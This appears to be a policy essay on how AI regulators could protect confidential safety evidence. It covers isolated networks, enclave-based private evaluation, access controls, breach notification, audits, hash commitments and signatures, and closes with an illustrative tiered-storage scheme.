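The hackers who breached the OCC read banks' confidential information in ordinary email accounts. An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a stolen password or a flaw in a remote-access gateway is not enough to reach the files on it. The EPA has long kept its most sensitive chemical data on such a network. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to notify the agency before they make a new chemical in the United States, and the notice can include the chemical's identity and how the company makes it.

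The EPA's *TSCA CBI Training* says that staff may not process or store confidential business information on an internet-connected computer "under any circumstances". The computers they use must be in approved secure areas. However, the course now has a section on using a remote desktop, which displays files held on another machine. Some staff can evidently view the data from outside the secure areas, and an intruder who controlled one of their computers might be able to read the screen.

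No public report appears to describe hackers stealing files from the isolated network. But the system has been unreliable. In 2023 the EPA Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, counted 19 outage notices for the confidential systems over about nine months, 16 of them during working hours. One fault lasted two days. Staff could not always log in, and until September 2021 the software did not track changes to documents.

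Between 2017 and 2022, the EPA completed fewer than 10% of its new chemical reviews within the 90-day legal limit. Outdated systems and staff shortages both contributed, so how much of the delay isolation caused is unknown. In November 2025 the agency was still working on the auditors' recommendations, according to the National Law Review.

Isolation also protects a file only while it stays on the isolated network. Companies send the EPA their notices through an ordinary internet portal, and courts can order the agency to hand files over. On 23 January 2026, the EPA told companies that it would release their unredacted notices to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit unless the companies went to court within 30 days, according to *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Keller and Heckman. The plaintiffs and their outside lawyers had to keep the material confidential and return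 or destroy it within 90 days of the end of the case. Lawyers writing on Mondaq complained that these terms were much weaker than the EPA's own protections and offered no satisfactory remedy for an accidental disclosure.

An isolated network is best suited to a small number of AI safety documents, such as descriptions of weaknesses that a developer has not fixed. It is less suitable for live tests of a large model, which need far more computing power than such a network is likely to have. If a regulator also puts routine files on the network, staff will be tempted to copy them somewhere more convenient.

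### Hardware that runs a test without revealing it

A tester may want to keep its questions secret from a developer that wants to keep its model private, and normally one of them has to trust the other. Ben Bucknall and colleagues argued in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025) that outside evaluation needs to protect both the questions and the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites their paper alongside work on audits that reveal neither the data nor the model.

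Some processors have a secure mode, often called an enclave, that could test an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. The developer and the tester first agree on a program that runs the test and reports only the score. The chip loads the program into encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running. The developer and the tester each check this statement. The developer sends the encrypted model, the tester sends the encrypted questions, and each releases its decryption key only to that program. The program runs the test, reports the score and erases everything else.

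OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of a secret one. It showed that the steps can work together, but not that they would work for a frontier model spread over many chips.

The protection also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from the secure modes of Intel and AMD server chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access, which a developer would have if it hosted the test in its own data centre. The developer could then try to read the questions, so the machine would be better placed at a site that neither side controls.

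This secrecy would limit what regulators learn. A score does not show why the model failed, and a fixed program cannot follow up on a strange answer as a human tester would. The method is most useful for repeating a known test on each new version of a model.

Human testers could do the exploratory work in a secure evaluation environment, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends when access would otherwise expose valuable secrets. They can run their own tests and examine the model's responses there, while controls stop them from taking sensitive material out. This gives them much more freedom than an enclave does, but they have to trust the operator not to monitor their questions.

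### Limits on readers and copies

The FDIC employee who took living wills and the inspector who leaked KPMG's 2016 list both had access to files they probably did not need for their work. A regulator can limit each employee's access to the files they need, end that access on a set date, and log who opens each file. It can also put a different hidden mark in each reader's copy, which can help trace a leaked document but not a leak in which someone reads the contents over the phone.

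The EPA's *TSCA CBI Protection Manual* (2003) shows how much clerical work such controls take. A document control officer checks that an employee has clearance, logs the document out and follows up if it is not returned within a year. Employees undergo a yearly audit of the confidential documents they hold. With few exceptions, only control officers may destroy a tracked document, and they must record its destruction. They are also generally the only staff who may photocopy one, according to the EPA's *TSCA CBI Training*.

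The EPA's *New TSCA CBI Documents, Working Papers* leaves a gap in this system by exempting notes, drafts and printouts from logging while they stay with the person who made them. Logging all of them would be impractical, but an analyst's notes may contain the most sensitive fact in a submission. An AI regulator could at least forbid staff to copy the wording of a jailbreak into their notes.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave (OPCW, 2015). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the organisation's head to open an investigation promptly if a member country alleges a breach, and to discipline staff who break their obligations. Countries decide how secret their own submissions are and how to deliver them (OPCW, 2008). This may make them more willing to submit, but an AI developer with the same right could mark everything as top secret and make the evidence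 almost unusable. A regulator would do better to publish its own criteria for secrecy and let developers appeal.

These rules have not prevented every leak from the OPCW. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. The organisation's investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Under the agreements, the OPCW could hold people responsible, but it could not retrieve the document. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to hack the organisation's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. Neither incident is known to have exposed a chemical company's secrets.

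Tight limits on who can read evidence can also make risks harder to spot. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions compartmentalised audits, in which different auditors examine different parts of a company. A careless or dishonest auditor can leak only one part. But two minor weaknesses in different parts may be dangerous together, so somebody has to be allowed to see both. A small group of senior evaluators could have this wider access, with closer monitoring.

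### Telling developers quickly

A regulator can make stolen material less useful to the thief by quickly notifying the company that submitted it. Fast notice matters more for AI evidence than for many other submissions, because an AI developer can often block a stolen jailbreak or cancel stolen login details within a day, whereas a drug maker can't change a stolen formula. A regulator that spends weeks identifying every affected file before it notifies the developer gives the thief that time to use the jailbreak or login details.

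American bank regulators have promised to notify banks of a breach within 72 hours, but the 72 hours don't begin until an agency knows which banks are affected. An AI regulator could instead count from when it confirms that an intruder has been in a system holding submissions. It would tell every developer with files in that system to assume the intruder had copied them.

The regulator needs a current list of security contacts and an index showing where it stores each developer's files. The OCC had no such index for its mailboxes. The regulator should keep both the list and the index outside the system that holds the submissions. Staff also have to report problems internally at once. The EPA's 2003 manual gives its staff one working day to tell a supervisor that a document may be missing, and two to report it in writing.

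Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a developer may then disable a safe product or stop cooperating for no reason. A leaked warning could also alert the attackers before investigators have removed them. The regulator can reduce both risks by phoning a few named people first and sending a confirmed account later.

### Security audits by outsiders

CISA and the OCC both learned of their intrusions from outsiders. An independent audit can show a regulator its weaknesses earlier. Developers who can see at least a summary of the audit also get better evidence of security than the regulator's own assurances.

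Audits can uncover weak access controls in the systems regulators use to receive data. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Central Data Exchange System* (2025) examined the portal that receives environmental data for the agency. It found that more than 85,000 accounts were still active after over 60 days without use, and that the pesticides office had given 102 foreign users access without verifying their identities. The portal also accepted "aa123<>" as a last name. These failings are ordinary, but they could let an impostor into a system that feeds data to many of the agency's more secure systems.

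The audit was less successful at getting the problems fixed. An outside assessor had already reported significant weaknesses in March 2022, and the EPA had not corrected them. The inspector general's staff worked on the audit from August 2022 to December 2024, and when they published it in April 2025, six of its 14 recommendations were still unresolved. Attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, so an AI regulator would also need to test its systems continuously and disconnect any system with a serious weakness that isn't fixed by a set deadline.

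An audit report is itself sensitive because an attacker could use it to find weaknesses. A regulator could publish the number, severity and age of the weaknesses and withhold the technical details until the weaknesses are fixed. Audits also take up security staff's time, but they hinder oversight less than most other measures because they don't reduce what evaluators can see.

### Checking a file the regulator does not hold

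If a developer keeps the evidence, the regulator can use a hash commitment to tell whether anyone has changed it. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, called a digest. With SHA-256, a common standard, the digest has 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to rebuild a file from its digest or to create two different files with the same one.

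A commitment works as follows:

1. The developer finishes a file, such as the full record of a safety test, and generates a long random string.
2. It joins the random string to the file and calculates the digest of the two together.
3. It sends the digest to the regulator, which records the date and publishes the digest.
4. The developer stores the file and the random string.
5. Months or years later, the regulator asks for both, or goes to the developer's premises to use them.
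6. The regulator repeats the calculation. If the result matches the digest it recorded, the file is the same one that the developer had on the original date. If it doesn't match, something has changed.

Including a long random string when calculating a file's digest prevents a thief from guessing the file's contents. If the file were a standard form that varied only in a single score from 0.0 to 100.0, there would be only 1,001 possible versions. Without the string, a thief could quickly calculate the digest of each version and see which one matched. With it, there are far too many possibilities to try. The regulator can therefore publish its register of digests without revealing anything about the files. Publication also prevents the regulator, or an intruder in its systems, from altering the register unnoticed.

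A digest mismatch does not always prove cheating, because opening and saving a document in newer software can change the file invisibly. Developers should therefore store an untouched original and make any corrections in a new file with its own digest.

A matching digest shows that the file has not changed since a certain date, but not that its contents were true on that date. If a developer invents its test results and then calculates the digest, the invented file will pass the check.

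A digest doesn't prove that the evidence is complete. A developer could run a test ten times and lodge a digest only for the best result. The regulator can make this harder by requiring the developer to lodge its test plan before it starts, so that a missing result stands out. The developer could also lodge all ten digests and later produce only the file it prefers. The regulator can prevent this by numbering the digests and demanding every file on the list. But no calculation can reveal a test that the developer never mentioned, so the regulator needs on-site evaluators, computer logs, whistleblowers or its own tests to find one.

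### Signatures and forged leaks

A digital signature adds proof of who issued a document. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody changes a word, the check fails. A developer that signs its submissions cannot easily deny that it sent them, unless it can show that someone stole its key.

Signatures also help when a forged document circulates as a leak. If a regulator signs every official finding, it can point out that a supposed finding about a dangerous model carries no valid signature. This does not prove forgery, because a thief can remove the signature from a genuine document, so the regulator would have to check its own records before calling the document a forgery. Signatures also do not help much when the leaked messages are mostly genuine, as the vaccine emails were.

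Signing documents can help a thief, since a valid signature proves to buyers and journalists that a stolen file is real. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the signatures in a separate register. It could then say whether a particular document is genuine without letting everyone check the rest. But the regulator might expose forgeries and stay silent about genuine documents that embarrass it, so an inspector general or a court should also be able to consult the register.

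### The case for letting regulators keep copies

Critics can object that a regulator without copies relies on the firm it polices to produce the evidence. The firm could destroy a damaging file, delay handing it over or claim that it never existed. A digest would reveal whether the firm had swapped the file for another, but it can't restore a deleted one.

A law could require developers to keep the evidence. California and Illinois already make developers keep unredacted versions of certain documents for at least five years, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep their documentation for ten. For on-site review to work, the law must also cover the raw test records. A regulator could also require developers to repeat a test or stop offering the model if they cannot produce a file whose digest they submitted.

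The regulator also needs the power to get the file from an unwilling firm. The NRC can demand unrestricted access to a plant's records of regulated activities. It can issue a suspension order if a company does not reasonably cooperate, so it doesn't expect to need subpoenas often. EU competition inspectors can enter a company's offices, copy its records and seal rooms. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not appear to let the AI Office search a developer's premises. In the US, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, though prosecutors have to prove intent.

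A regulator that can require companies to retain evidence, and can seize it, has an answer to the objection that it might lose access to evidence left with them. The British and American testing institutes have no such powers, and a company could end their access in a dispute. The institutes therefore have a strong case for keeping the results of their own tests, though not the dangerous details.

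Even a powerful regulator should keep some copies, because it may have to defend a decision in court after the developer has gone out of business or moved its data abroad. The NRC generally files any document its staff considered in reaching a regulatory decision, including drafts. An AI regulator could file just the pages it relied on and leave the rest with the developer.

### One submission in six tiers

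Suppose a developer gives a regulator its evidence about a new model on 1 March 2027 and releases the model on 1 April. Testers have found 40 jailbreaks, and the developer has blocked all but three. The regulator has power over the developer and sorts the material by how much harm a thief could do with it.

| Material | Place of storage | Readers | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and summary of results | Regulator's website | Anyone | None |
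| Full risk report, with methods and scores but no dangerous details | Regulator's encrypted internal system | Twelve named staff | 1 April 2029 |
| Descriptions of the three unfixed weaknesses | Regulator's isolated network | Four named staff | 30 days after the regulator confirms the fixes, and no later than 1 October 2027 without written renewal |
| Wording of the 40 jailbreaks and the model's dangerous answers | Reading room at the developer | Two evaluators | The developer keeps the originals until 1 April 2037, and the regulator has no copy |
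| Model weights and the regulator's secret questions, for one test | Secure hardware at an independent site | Nobody, since only the scores come out | 12 March 2027, when the test ends |
| Digests of every file above | Regulator's public register, with a copy at a custodian | Anyone | 1 April 2037 |

The dates are illustrative, and a US agency would need an approved records schedule that allowed them. The twelve staff can do most of their work from the full report without visiting the developer. The main drawback is that the two evaluators have to travel to check a jailbreak and can't easily compare it with one from another company, but this affects only a small part of the evidence.

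Hackers who broke into the internal system in June 2027 would get a report of interest to competitors, but no working jailbreak. Someone who bribed one of the twelve staff would get no more than that. An intruder who reached the isolated network in December 2027 would find nothing about this model unless an official had renewed the file.

In 2028 a criminal uses the model to plan an attack, and the developer says it had never seen the method before the attack. The regulator demands the jailbreak file and its random string and recomputes the digest. If the digest matches, the file has not changed since 1 March 2027, and the regulator can check whether it contains the method. If the developer has lost the file, it has broken its duty to keep it, but the two evaluators can still testify about what they read.
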